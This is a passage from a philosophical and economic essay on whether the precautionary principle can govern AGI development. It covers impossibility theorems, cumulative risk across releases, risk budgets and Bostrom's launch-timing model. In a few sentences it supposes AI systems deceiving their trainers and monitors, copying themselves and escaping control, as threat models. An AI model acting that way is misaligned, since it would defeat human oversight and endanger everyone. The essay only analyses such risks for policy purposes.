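Peterson regards the other conditions as fundamental and concludes that we should reject the precautionary principle. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves a stronger result that also makes the source of the conflict easier to see. He drops dominance and requires only that better chances of good outcomes can *at least* make up for some extra risk. This weaker requirement answers Steel's objection that people with only rough, qualitative information cannot say exactly what would balance a given risk.

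Suppose that a difference of one percentage point in the chance of extinction is large enough for the principle to apply. One plan has a 1 per cent chance of extinction. A second, third and fourth plan raise this to 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2 per cent, each with enough extra benefit to be at least as good as the one before. By transitivity, the fourth plan is at least as good as the first. But its chance of extinction is 1.2 points higher, so the first plan is better under the principle.

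This argument works only if the acceptable increases in risk add up to a large enough total. If each increase were half the size of the last, starting at half a point, the total would never reach a full point and there would be no contradiction. Stefánsson's framework rules this out with a technical condition. He considers the condition innocent, but says the possibility of rejecting it deserves study. Someone who rejected it would have to explain why each further increase needs so much more justification than the one before.

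Stefánsson also considers a version with a fixed limit, under which people should prefer an act whose chance of catastrophe is below the limit to one whose chance is above it. This version is consistent with transitivity but has another problem. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and two farm chemicals each have a separate 0.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator who considers each chemical alone may approve it for its benefits. Together, however, the chance is about 1.2 per cent, so the regulator has to reject the pair. The rule can therefore allow each chemical but forbid using both, even if they do not interact, and the same could happen with successive AI systems.

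### Boyer-Kassem's objections

Boyer-Kassem accepts that Peterson's proof is valid but attacks its premises in three ways.

He first argues that the theorem covers too few cases, because Peterson assumes that people can list the possible outcomes. Many advocates think precaution matters most when people can't, as with the ozone hole. Stefánsson concedes that his own results don't cover such cases either, but replies that a general principle is false if it goes wrong when people know the possible outcomes, regardless of what it implies in other cases.

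Boyer-Kassem's second objection is that the Archimedean condition assumes what advocates of precaution deny. They single out fatal outcomes because they think some outcomes are so bad that even enormous benefits cannot make up for them. He says this view unsurprisingly conflicts with a condition under which benefits can sometimes make up for such outcomes.

I think that objection succeeds against anyone who uses the theorem to accuse such an advocate of inconsistency.

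The argument has less force against the many advocates who accept some trade-offs. Stefánsson gives the example of AI research. Most people support it even though they know that scholars have warned of existential risks, because they expect fewer traffic deaths, less pollution and more accurate diagnoses. The example shows that people make such trade-offs, although those benefits may not require AGI.

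The problem also remains if survival and other goods are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. Stefánsson imagines someone who cannot rank a life with 4 units of pleasure and 6 of freedom against one with 6 of pleasure and 4 of freedom. The same person may still be sure that 10 of pleasure and 2 of freedom is at least as good as 2 of pleasure and 3 of freedom. Some trade-offs can therefore be possible between values without a common scale, which is all his theorem requires.

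Boyer-Kassem's last objection is that Peterson's formula uses only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. One method kills the repair team in a single scenario, which has a probability of 10 per cent. The other kills them in five scenarios with a probability of 5 per cent each, so it is more dangerous, with a total risk of 25 per cent. Peterson's formula nevertheless ranks the second method higher, because its most likely fatal scenario has a probability of 5 per cent rather than 10.

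Stefánsson answers that the five scenarios should count as one, since they all end the same way, and that the formula is meant only for cases where each act has a single fatal outcome. This defends the theorem, because any complete precautionary principle should still give the right answer in those simple cases. But it also makes the formula itself unsuitable for setting policy on AGI, which might cause a catastrophe in several different ways.

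In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), Peterson replied that he could answer each objection. Boyer-Kassem maintained his position in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). He doubted that anyone could extend the theorem to incommensurable outcomes, and that question remained open.

### Stewart's generalisation

Stewart shows that it can be done by asking which acts are acceptable choices from a given list, rather than which act people prefer. Two acts can both be acceptable without being equally good, because there may be no fact about which is better. He also allows that people may be unable to say which of two events is more likely. His results therefore cover both deep uncertainty and incommensurable values, where advocates had said the principle naturally applies.

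Stewart's first theorem uses weaker assumptions and needs only the precautionary principle and covariance. He drops dominance and any requirement that people can rank all their options.

His second theorem replaces the Archimedean condition with the very modest claim that there is at least one pair of acts, with the same possible outcomes and exactly one catastrophic outcome among them, where the second act is acceptable despite being sufficiently more likely to cause the catastrophe. For example, the first plan might have a 1 per cent chance of extinction, a 10 per cent chance of a great result and an 89 per cent chance of a modest one. For the second plan, those chances might be 3, 90 and 7 per cent. If two percentage points is a sufficient difference, the principle rules out the second plan. Anyone who thinks the second plan is acceptable, in this case or any other like it, has rejected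 the principle.

Put this way, the second theorem's two premises almost directly contradict each other, much as Boyer-Kassem suspected. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the real dispute is over whether any benefit could ever justify a substantially greater chance of catastrophe, rather than over deep uncertainty or incommensurability.

Stewart also suggests applying both kinds of reasoning in turn. People first discard every option that is not the best under at least one of the probabilities they consider reasonable. They then apply gamma-maximin to the options that remain. In the original three-column table, with the first two states equally likely if control is possible, building now is never the best option, so it is discarded. Gamma-maximin then gives the same choice between delay and never building as it did alone.

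Paul Bartha and his co-authors, whose work Stewart discusses, reverse the order and put avoiding catastrophe first. Their approach will appeal to people who think precaution should come before everything else, while Stewart's will appeal to those who want any precaution to be defensible as a trade-off under at least one reasonable estimate.

### Which versions escape

The theorems apply to rules that choose between options by comparing how likely they are to end in catastrophe. They do not apply to other versions of the principle, though some of those versions avoid them only by accepting other drawbacks.

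| Version | Effect of the theorems |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty is no excuse for inaction | None, because it does not rank options |
| Minimise the chance of catastrophe and treat equal chances as a tie | Conflicts with covariance |
| Minimise the chance of catastrophe and let benefits break ties | Escapes, but no benefit can justify any extra risk |
| Avoid catastrophe only when the difference in likelihood is large enough | Conflicts with transitivity if it allows trade-offs |
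| Keep the chance of catastrophe below a limit | Keeps transitivity, but separate approvals can add up to too much risk |
| Maximin under complete ignorance | Escapes, because there are no likelihoods to compare |
| Gamma-maximin | Escapes by weighing benefits against catastrophe |
| Rules about belief or procedure | None, because they do not choose between options |

Maximin's way of avoiding the contradiction is of limited use for AGI. Even people who cannot give a probability of extinction can usually say that it is more likely if developers release a system untested than if they test it first. Since extinction is possible either way, maximin treats the two options as equally good, while covariance does not. The Rawls–Gardiner conditions stop maximin from applying in many such cases, but to do so they must exclude cases where people can roughly compare likelihoods, as well as those where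 they know exact probabilities.

A regulator who grants a licence must decide how much risk is too much. This means applying a limit, even if licensing may look like a matter of procedure, so the difficulty that Stefánsson found in limits applies here too.

Peterson himself accepts the principle as a guide to belief. In *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson, 2007), he discusses a 2006 drug trial in London in which six healthy volunteers were given a new antibody at almost the same time and became critically ill. He thinks it would be wrong to stop such trials, because their benefits outweigh their risks. But researchers who had expected the drug to be dangerous would not have given it to everyone at once. He argues that, when assessing risks, it is usually worse to wrongly believe something is safe than to wrongly believe it is hazardous.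 By the same reasoning, a developer who suspected that a new AI system was hiding dangerous abilities might first run it on isolated computers.

Steel wants precaution to guide beliefs, decisions and the choice of decision rules. Manson objects that this counts the same harm two or three times. If cautious scientists raise their estimate of the danger from an AI system, and a regulator then applies a cautious rule to that estimate, the regulator may reject the system because of the combined caution, even though the evidence alone would not justify doing so.

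## How much risk is acceptable, for one release and for the whole series

A regulator who licenses AI systems has to decide how high a chance of catastrophe is too high. A limit of zero is unworkable because even crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster, as the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He would not object to the release of an AI system with a 10⁻³⁰ probability of ending civilisation, but he would object if a taxi driver offered to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car.

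### Attempts to set a number

In *Should GPT exist?*, published in early 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as why anything exists at all. Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, said that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

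Some readers took this figure for his estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* he explained that it was only the risk he would tolerate. He then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent, coincidentally the same figure. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

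A 2 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 160 million deaths on average. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. Including the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future, a figure he takes from Bostrom, raises that average to 10 billion. He does not treat these averages as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads back towards Pascal's wager. He gives no exact value for his own Faust parameter, but says it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

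A Faust parameter is also one person's preference about a risk that everyone bears, and unlike the taxi driver, that person may not have asked the others. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent from voters who understand the risk. He doesn't ask for unanimous consent, because if every person on Earth could veto a project, as a patient can refuse an operation, nobody could do anything that affected many people.

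The best-known precedent comes from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped if the chance of such a disaster had been above "approximately three in one million". Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the odds as one in three million, about nine times lower. Compton may never have set a limit. The same article reports that the physicist Hans Bethe later rejected Buck's account as a complete misunderstanding and insisted that an atomic bomb could not possibly have set the air on fire.

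Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin calculated that burning air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that this held even on very generous assumptions about how hot a fission bomb could get. Yet their 1946 report ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

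Häggström compares this with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and called for more research. Both projects went ahead. The physicists could calculate a margin of safety because they knew the laws that govern how hot gas loses energy, but nobody has a theory for calculating one for an AI system.

Other industries work to numerical limits on risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 a year for severe damage to a reactor's core. Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. These risks still add up, so 400 reactors that only just met the benchmark would have one severely damaged core about every 25 years. A society can survive that and build better reactors afterwards, so it can tolerate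 a limit that applies to each reactor separately.

AI companies have not set comparable figures. Sixteen companies pledged in Seoul in May 2024 to define the point at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable" (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Under the pledge, a company can define that point by what a model can do, without saying how likely harm is.

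### Why a limit on each release fails

Suppose a regulator adopted Aaronson's 2 per cent as the limit for each new system. Häggström warns that if the limit applies to GPT-5, it presumably applies again to GPT-6 and GPT-7, and to every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carries a separate 2 per cent risk of human extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 49 per cent for 35 releases.

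Aaronson's 2 per cent was the total risk he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, however many systems it took to find them. Someone who accepts that total for the whole of AI development has to demand a far lower risk for each release.

A stricter limit on each release only postpones the problem. If each release carries a risk of one in 10,000, the chance of surviving them all falls to a half after about 6,900 releases. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, build a version of the precautionary principle on this fact. They borrow the idea of ruin from the mathematics of gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses everything cannot bet again, so winnings he might have made later do not help him. If he keeps making bets that each have a small chance of ruining him,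 he will eventually go broke with probability 1. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

They add that harm that lasts forever is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. They apply all this only to harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system. Small-scale nuclear power is exempt because its accidents stay local. An uncontrolled AGI would clearly qualify, since it could copy itself across the internet.

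### Whether ruin is really inevitable

The theorem is correct, but it assumes that each release is a new gamble and that the risk does not shrink towards zero. The table shows how much these assumptions matter over 35 releases, in five invented cases that all start with a 2 per cent risk.

| How the risk behaves | Chance of catastrophe over 35 releases |
|---|---|
| Stays at 2%, independently each time | 51% |
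| Comes from one flaw that all systems either share or lack, and that would show at the first release | 2% |
| Halves with each release | 4% |
| Falls to a half of its first value, then a third, then a quarter, and so on | 8% |
| Rises by a twentieth with each release | 85% |

If the risk halves each time, the total risk does not exceed 4 per cent even if the releases continue for ever. In the fourth case ruin is eventually certain, but the total risk after a million releases is only about 25 per cent. A theorem about endless repetition is therefore little help in judging the risk of a series that might last a few decades.

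AI development has features of several rows. Companies train their systems in similar ways, so a flaw in one firm's method of control is probably present in others. Companies also learn from failures and repair the flaws they find, although nobody can learn from the catastrophe itself. As systems become more capable, a flaw that is harmless in a weak system might be fatal in a strong one, so the risk could rise even while engineers keep correcting mistakes.

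Taleb and colleagues also hold that a record without ruin is no argument against the possibility of ruin. They are right, but such a record is still evidence about the probability of ruin. If each of 35 past releases had carried an independent risk of 20 per cent, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 1 in 2,500, so a risk that high is hard to believe after 35 safe releases. A risk of 2 per cent each would remain quite credible, since about half of such series end safely. But the record covers only the systems people have already built.

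Holding back can also lead to ruin. Aaronson put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century well above 2 per cent even without AI, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. Suppose, using invented figures, that those dangers pose a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and that building AGI would halve that chance but add a one-time 2 per cent risk. Building AGI would then give humanity the better chance of surviving any period longer than about 40 years. The ruin theorem implies that both choices eventually end in catastrophe, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Treating the loss as infinite does not settle the choice either, because both options carry some chance of it.

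The remaining part of the ruin argument is still important because it shows that people who intend to repeat a risk of extinction cannot judge it as a one-off. The benefit of one release is therefore a poor guide to whether the series is worthwhile. Aaronson's gamble is worthwhile only if the 2 per cent covers the whole series. With ten such risks, it would take about 400 years to break even.

### One release or all of them

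The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, argues that this is a general problem for precautionary principles. Risks grave and likely enough to trigger a principle usually build up over many decisions, so a principle that considers only the decision at hand may never apply. To be useful, a precautionary principle must constrain a whole sequence of decisions.

Thoma then argues that a principle of this sort also encourages developers to put off stopping. The threshold for acceptable risk is vague, so no single release ever seems to cross it, and a developer can always promise to stop after the next one. People tend to ignore risks they have already survived, and a firm that restarts its count of the risk after each success will always find itself well below the limit.

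The firm has a point that past luck does not make the next release any more dangerous, and a decision-maker who looks only at the future has no reason to count it. But a regulator who ignores past risks will end up allowing much more risk than anyone intended. The regulator can avoid this by fixing the limit in advance and keeping to it. *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* reaches a similar result for environmental damage with a hidden tipping point. A restriction imposed at the start can improve commitment, and it is the best policy when people are unlikely to pass the tipping point early, because they would otherwise increase their activity too fast.

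In 2025, Vredenburgh asked whether to assess AI products individually or together, a question that comes from applying Thoma's argument to AI. The principle will probably favour releasing each new system when it is assessed individually, but favour caution when the whole set is assessed together, so a regulator cannot find a policy that is right on both views. Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose between them according to how far ahead they happen to look, and their record on climate change makes her pessimistic.

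The precautionary principle may not specify whether to limit the risk of one release or of the whole series, but there is a good reason to prefer the whole series. People want to know whether they will survive AI development, and that depends on the total risk from all releases. Assessing a single release is a useful shortcut only when that total is sure to be small.

A limit on the total risk from a whole series of releases is hard to apply in practice. Stefánsson points out that to be sure of respecting such a limit, a regulator would have to consider every farm chemical at once, including those for which nobody has yet sought approval. That is impossible for chemicals, and AI poses a similar problem because nobody knows what systems firms will want to release in ten years.

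### A budget for the total

With a risk budget, the regulator doesn't have to foresee every system. It sets the total risk and gives each release a share. A budget of 1 per cent over 50 releases allows about 0.02 per cent each, or one in 5,000, which is a hundredth of Aaronson's figure. If firms made only five releases, each could carry a risk of 0.2 per cent. This rewards firms for releasing fewer systems, but it might also encourage them to take bigger and more dangerous steps between releases.

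Space agencies have tried something like this. In 1964 the international Committee on Space Research warned that microbes from Earth might spoil the search for life on Mars, possibly forever. According to the National Academies' *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), the committee then capped the total probability of contamination at one in 1,000 for all spacefaring nations and allotted each a fraction of it. The American share was divided among individual missions.

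Dividing a risk budget among AI companies would be harder. Equal shares would reward anyone who founded a new company just to claim a share. A regulator could let firms trade their shares, so that those with safer methods could sell what they did not need. But each firm would then profit from understating its own risk, so someone independent would have to estimate it. The budget would also have to cover systems that a company uses only internally, because, as Häggström notes, a dangerous system can do harm while its makers are still testing it.

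Rivals outside the agreement are the greatest problem. *Contamination of Mars*, by Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, describes two papers in favour of abandoning the Mars standards, one on the grounds that Soviet spacecraft might already have carried microbes there. An AI company could likewise argue that a foreign competitor had used up the whole risk budget. The argument has some force for Mars, because the first contamination of a planet can happen only once. It is weaker for AGI, because if the competitor's release has not caused a catastrophe, there is still everything to lose, and each further release adds to the danger.

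Even if everyone accepted a risk budget, people would still have to recognise a risk of one in 5,000. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a risk is below that level, from trouble-free trials alone, takes about 15,000 independent trials, and nobody will ever have that many comparable releases of AGI. Expert opinion is no substitute, because the median estimates in the forecasting tournament described earlier differed by a factor of eight. Raman and colleagues warn that for rare catastrophes such estimates may give a very broad range instead of a clear line, and they recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety.

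Engineers usually reach small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. Suppose a dangerous system could cause a catastrophe only if its training, monitoring and containment all failed, and each had a 5 per cent chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is then 0.0125 per cent, which is within the limit. But this assumes that the failures are independent. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that something defeats all three at once, such as a system clever enough to deceive its trainers and monitors, the true risk is at least 1 per cent, so one release uses up the entire budget.

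The Mars rules had the same weakness. They depended on an estimate of the probability that a microbe from Earth would grow on another planet, and nobody could measure that probability directly. When American advisers chose specific values for it in the 1970s, spacecraft bound for Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune no longer needed any decontamination to comply.

A budget is therefore more useful for rejecting releases than for approving them. If credible estimates of a system's risk run from 0.5 to 5 per cent, the system fails a limit of 0.02 per cent whichever estimate is right. If they run from 0.001 to 1 per cent, the decision depends on how the regulator treats the uncertainty. A regulator may have to refuse every advanced system if it counts unmeasured risks as too high, and may never refuse any if it counts them as acceptable.

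## What delay would cost the people alive now

A regulator who refuses to license an AI system also keeps people from whatever good it would have done them. If the system would have cured a fatal disease, people die because of the refusal. Critics of precaution usually mention losses that look small beside extinction, such as slower vaccine development. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a far larger loss, the many centuries of life that superintelligence might give everyone now alive.

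Bostrom still thinks that superintelligence could kill everyone, but he argues that going without it is fatal too. About 170,000 people die every day, and unless medicine changes radically, everyone now alive will die within roughly a century. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, rather than to a player of Russian roulette, who can stay safe by not pulling the trigger.

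For this analysis, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it would kill about eight billion people, and the loss of all later generations is not counted.

### Where the 97 per cent comes from

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. He assumes that superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

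Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

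The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so launching is better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the limits rise to 98.6 per cent with 1,400 years and to 67 per cent with 60 years.

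These limits apply only if everyone benefits. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the rich might keep the treatments for themselves. If only one person in ten received them, average life expectancy would rise to 176 years and the limit would fall from 97 to 77 per cent. If only one in a hundred did, the limit would be 25 per cent.

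They also assume that a year of life a thousand years from now matters as much as one next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom's appendix gives a formula for this. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years at today's value, while 40 years are worth about 18. The limit on acceptable risk is then 44 per cent, which is still very high but less than half the figure people usually quote from the paper.

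### How long to wait

A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option most people favour, which is to wait until superintelligence is safer. Bostrom therefore builds a second model, in which safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year. If the risk is *p*₀ now, it is *P*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years, where *r* measures the speed of safety progress. (A fall of 10 per cent a year means that *r* is about 0.105.) Someone alive today can then expect this many more years of life if the launch comes at time *t*:

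*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*(*t*))/*m*₁

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

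With *m*₀ at 1/40, each year of waiting carries a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch. Waiting is worthwhile only while a year of safety research reduces the launch's risk enough to offset that. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the two effects balance when it reaches about 19 per cent, because another year would then reduce it by only about two percentage points.

The table gives the launch level for several rates of progress, followed by the best waits for different starting risks.

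| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

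(Bostrom's own table has 14 years in place of 31, but a commenter who reran the model found the slip, and his formula confirms the correction.)

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If research hardly reduces the risk, people who wait grow old and die for almost no gain in safety. If research reduces the risk very quickly, the risk is soon low and there is little reason to wait longer. The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still fast enough to justify the delay.

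The best time to launch can depend heavily on assumptions about value. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the basic model favours launching at once. Discounting the future by 3 per cent a year changes the best wait to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the model again favours launching at once. If extra years matter somewhat less to people who already have many, the best wait becomes 4.4 years. The results vary less when safety improves faster. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the same four sets of assumptions give waits of between about 7 and 11 years, though the risk at launch under the last set is still 21 per cent.

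The model's simplified constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay, because most people alive today are decades from death. That rate means 200 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. With the actual death rate and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent, rather than 19 per cent. From a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best wait is then about ten years instead of eight months. The 97 per cent limit does not change, because it depends only on how many years people have left in total.

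The same formula implies that people of different ages should disagree about when to launch. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence would give everyone, so a few years of delay would add almost nothing to that person's risk of death. Someone very old, with a constant 10 per cent chance of dying each year, would want to launch once the risk from launching fell below about 48 per cent. Bostrom adds that the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst-off should favour shorter delays.

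### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after AGI becomes technically possible, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them, and to slow as the easier problems run out. He therefore considers the time until AGI exists separately from any pause between that point and full deployment.

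In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which covers the two fast periods and nearly halves the risk. If it starts at 5 per cent, the best pause is about four months.

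If people could also speed up the development of AGI, the best plan in this scenario, which has a 50 per cent starting risk, would be to skip the first five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The safety research from those five years would be lost, so the risk at launch would be 26 per cent instead of 20. Skipping them is still worthwhile in the model because about 12 per cent of people would die during that time. At the actual death rate, only about 4 per cent would die, so hurrying would lower people's chance of living to see a successful launch. Hurrying could still be the better choice if people strongly prefer to have the benefits sooner.

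The advice also depends on two things that nobody has established. One is that safety research will speed up when AGI arrives. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a version of Bostrom's timing condition but treats the productivity of safety research as unknown. In a scenario that takes its figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in a loss of human control. Doing much of the safety research first, while delaying each advance by no more than a year, reduces this to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the one-year limit on delay and the scenario's limit on monthly risk.

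The other assumption in Bostrom's model is that the danger comes only at launch. Gan also counts the danger of operating each system and training the next one, so a pause at the end comes too late to prevent a catastrophe earlier in development. If systems short of full AGI can escape control, hurrying through the early stages is much more dangerous than it looks in the model.

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or chips and algorithms might improve during it, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra safety work, because that pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up. An international prohibition could last longer, but he fears that it would become permanent.

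### Whether longer life justifies the risk

One commenter argued that the 97 per cent limit would also justify mass killing. In a footnote, Bostrom allows readers to treat the probability of doom as the expected share of the population that dies. The model therefore gives the same value to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, provided the survivors live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option. Yet for anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have descendants.

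Bostrom replied that the model shows only when launching increases life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable". He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing a technology to proceed, and that the killing would leave people with very unequal lifespans. These are good reasons not to treat life expectancy as a complete guide to what is right. But the paper's wording encourages the reading he rejects. The table that gives the 97 per cent limit is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", and the abstract describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting".

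In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the calculation ignores what people want. He suspects that ordinary people would not accept a 95 per cent risk, or even a 1 per cent risk, of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Bostrom answered a similar complaint on LessWrong by saying that one can work out what a choice would do for people without deciding who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds of an operation to a patient who will then choose. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not entitle anyone to act on the result.

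Häggström offers no survey to support his guess about what people want. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. He allows for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics studies. With that adjustment and no discounting, the limit falls only from 97 to about 93 per cent. But the studies measured how people value ordinary lengths of life, and extending the result to 1,400 years is a guess. Someone who would refuse the coin toss however long a life it offered must have a limit below 50 per cent.

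Another objection is that medicine might extend life without AGI. Bostrom considers a case where the death rate falls to the 1,400-year level as soon as AGI becomes possible, whether or not anyone deploys it. If AGI is already available and the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a lower discount rate of 1.5 per cent, it is about 15 years. One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom answered that ageing research has been slow so far, that new treatments might reach few people, and that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might come first. He agreed that AI short of superintelligence could speed up the research, and took this as another reason to pause late. That possibility also supports Aguirre's proposal to keep building specialised tools, because every disease they cure reduces what people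 lose by waiting for AGI.

### Extra wealth and extra years

The economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending the world. In this model, people should keep using AI as long as another year of growth is worth more than the added risk.

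Whether the 10 per cent gain is worth a 1 per cent risk depends on how much people value a year of life compared with a year's consumption. The gain is worth the risk as long as that ratio is below ten. In the United States it is about six, because officials value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and the ratio rises, so at some point they should stop taking the risk.

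When that point comes depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists express with a number, γ. If γ is 1 and today's consumption is set at 1, the ratio at consumption *c* is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches ten when people are 55 times as rich as today. In that case they should use the AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, the ratio is 7*c* − 1, which reaches ten when people are only 57 per cent richer, so they should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not use the AI at all for either γ.

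Jones's second model adds the possibility that AI lengthens lives. Society chooses once between using AI and never using it, and using it brings a single risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking if AI raises growth to 10 per cent or makes consumption infinite, both with and without AI also halving the death rate, which would raise the average lifespan to 200 years.

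| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, a year of life at consumption *c* gives a person well-being of 7 − 1/*c*. This is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so infinite wealth alone would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction. Because ordinary growth would eventually make people much richer anyway, the limit is half of that, about 7 per cent. Longer life keeps its value because it gives people more years, which are what extinction would take from them. Halving the death rate therefore raises the limit to more than 25 per cent, even if people care little about further wealth.

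Bostrom's case therefore depends mainly on longevity. If specialised AI and ordinary medicine could provide most of the extra years, AGI's main additional benefit would be wealth, which would justify a risk of only a few per cent with γ at 2 or 3.

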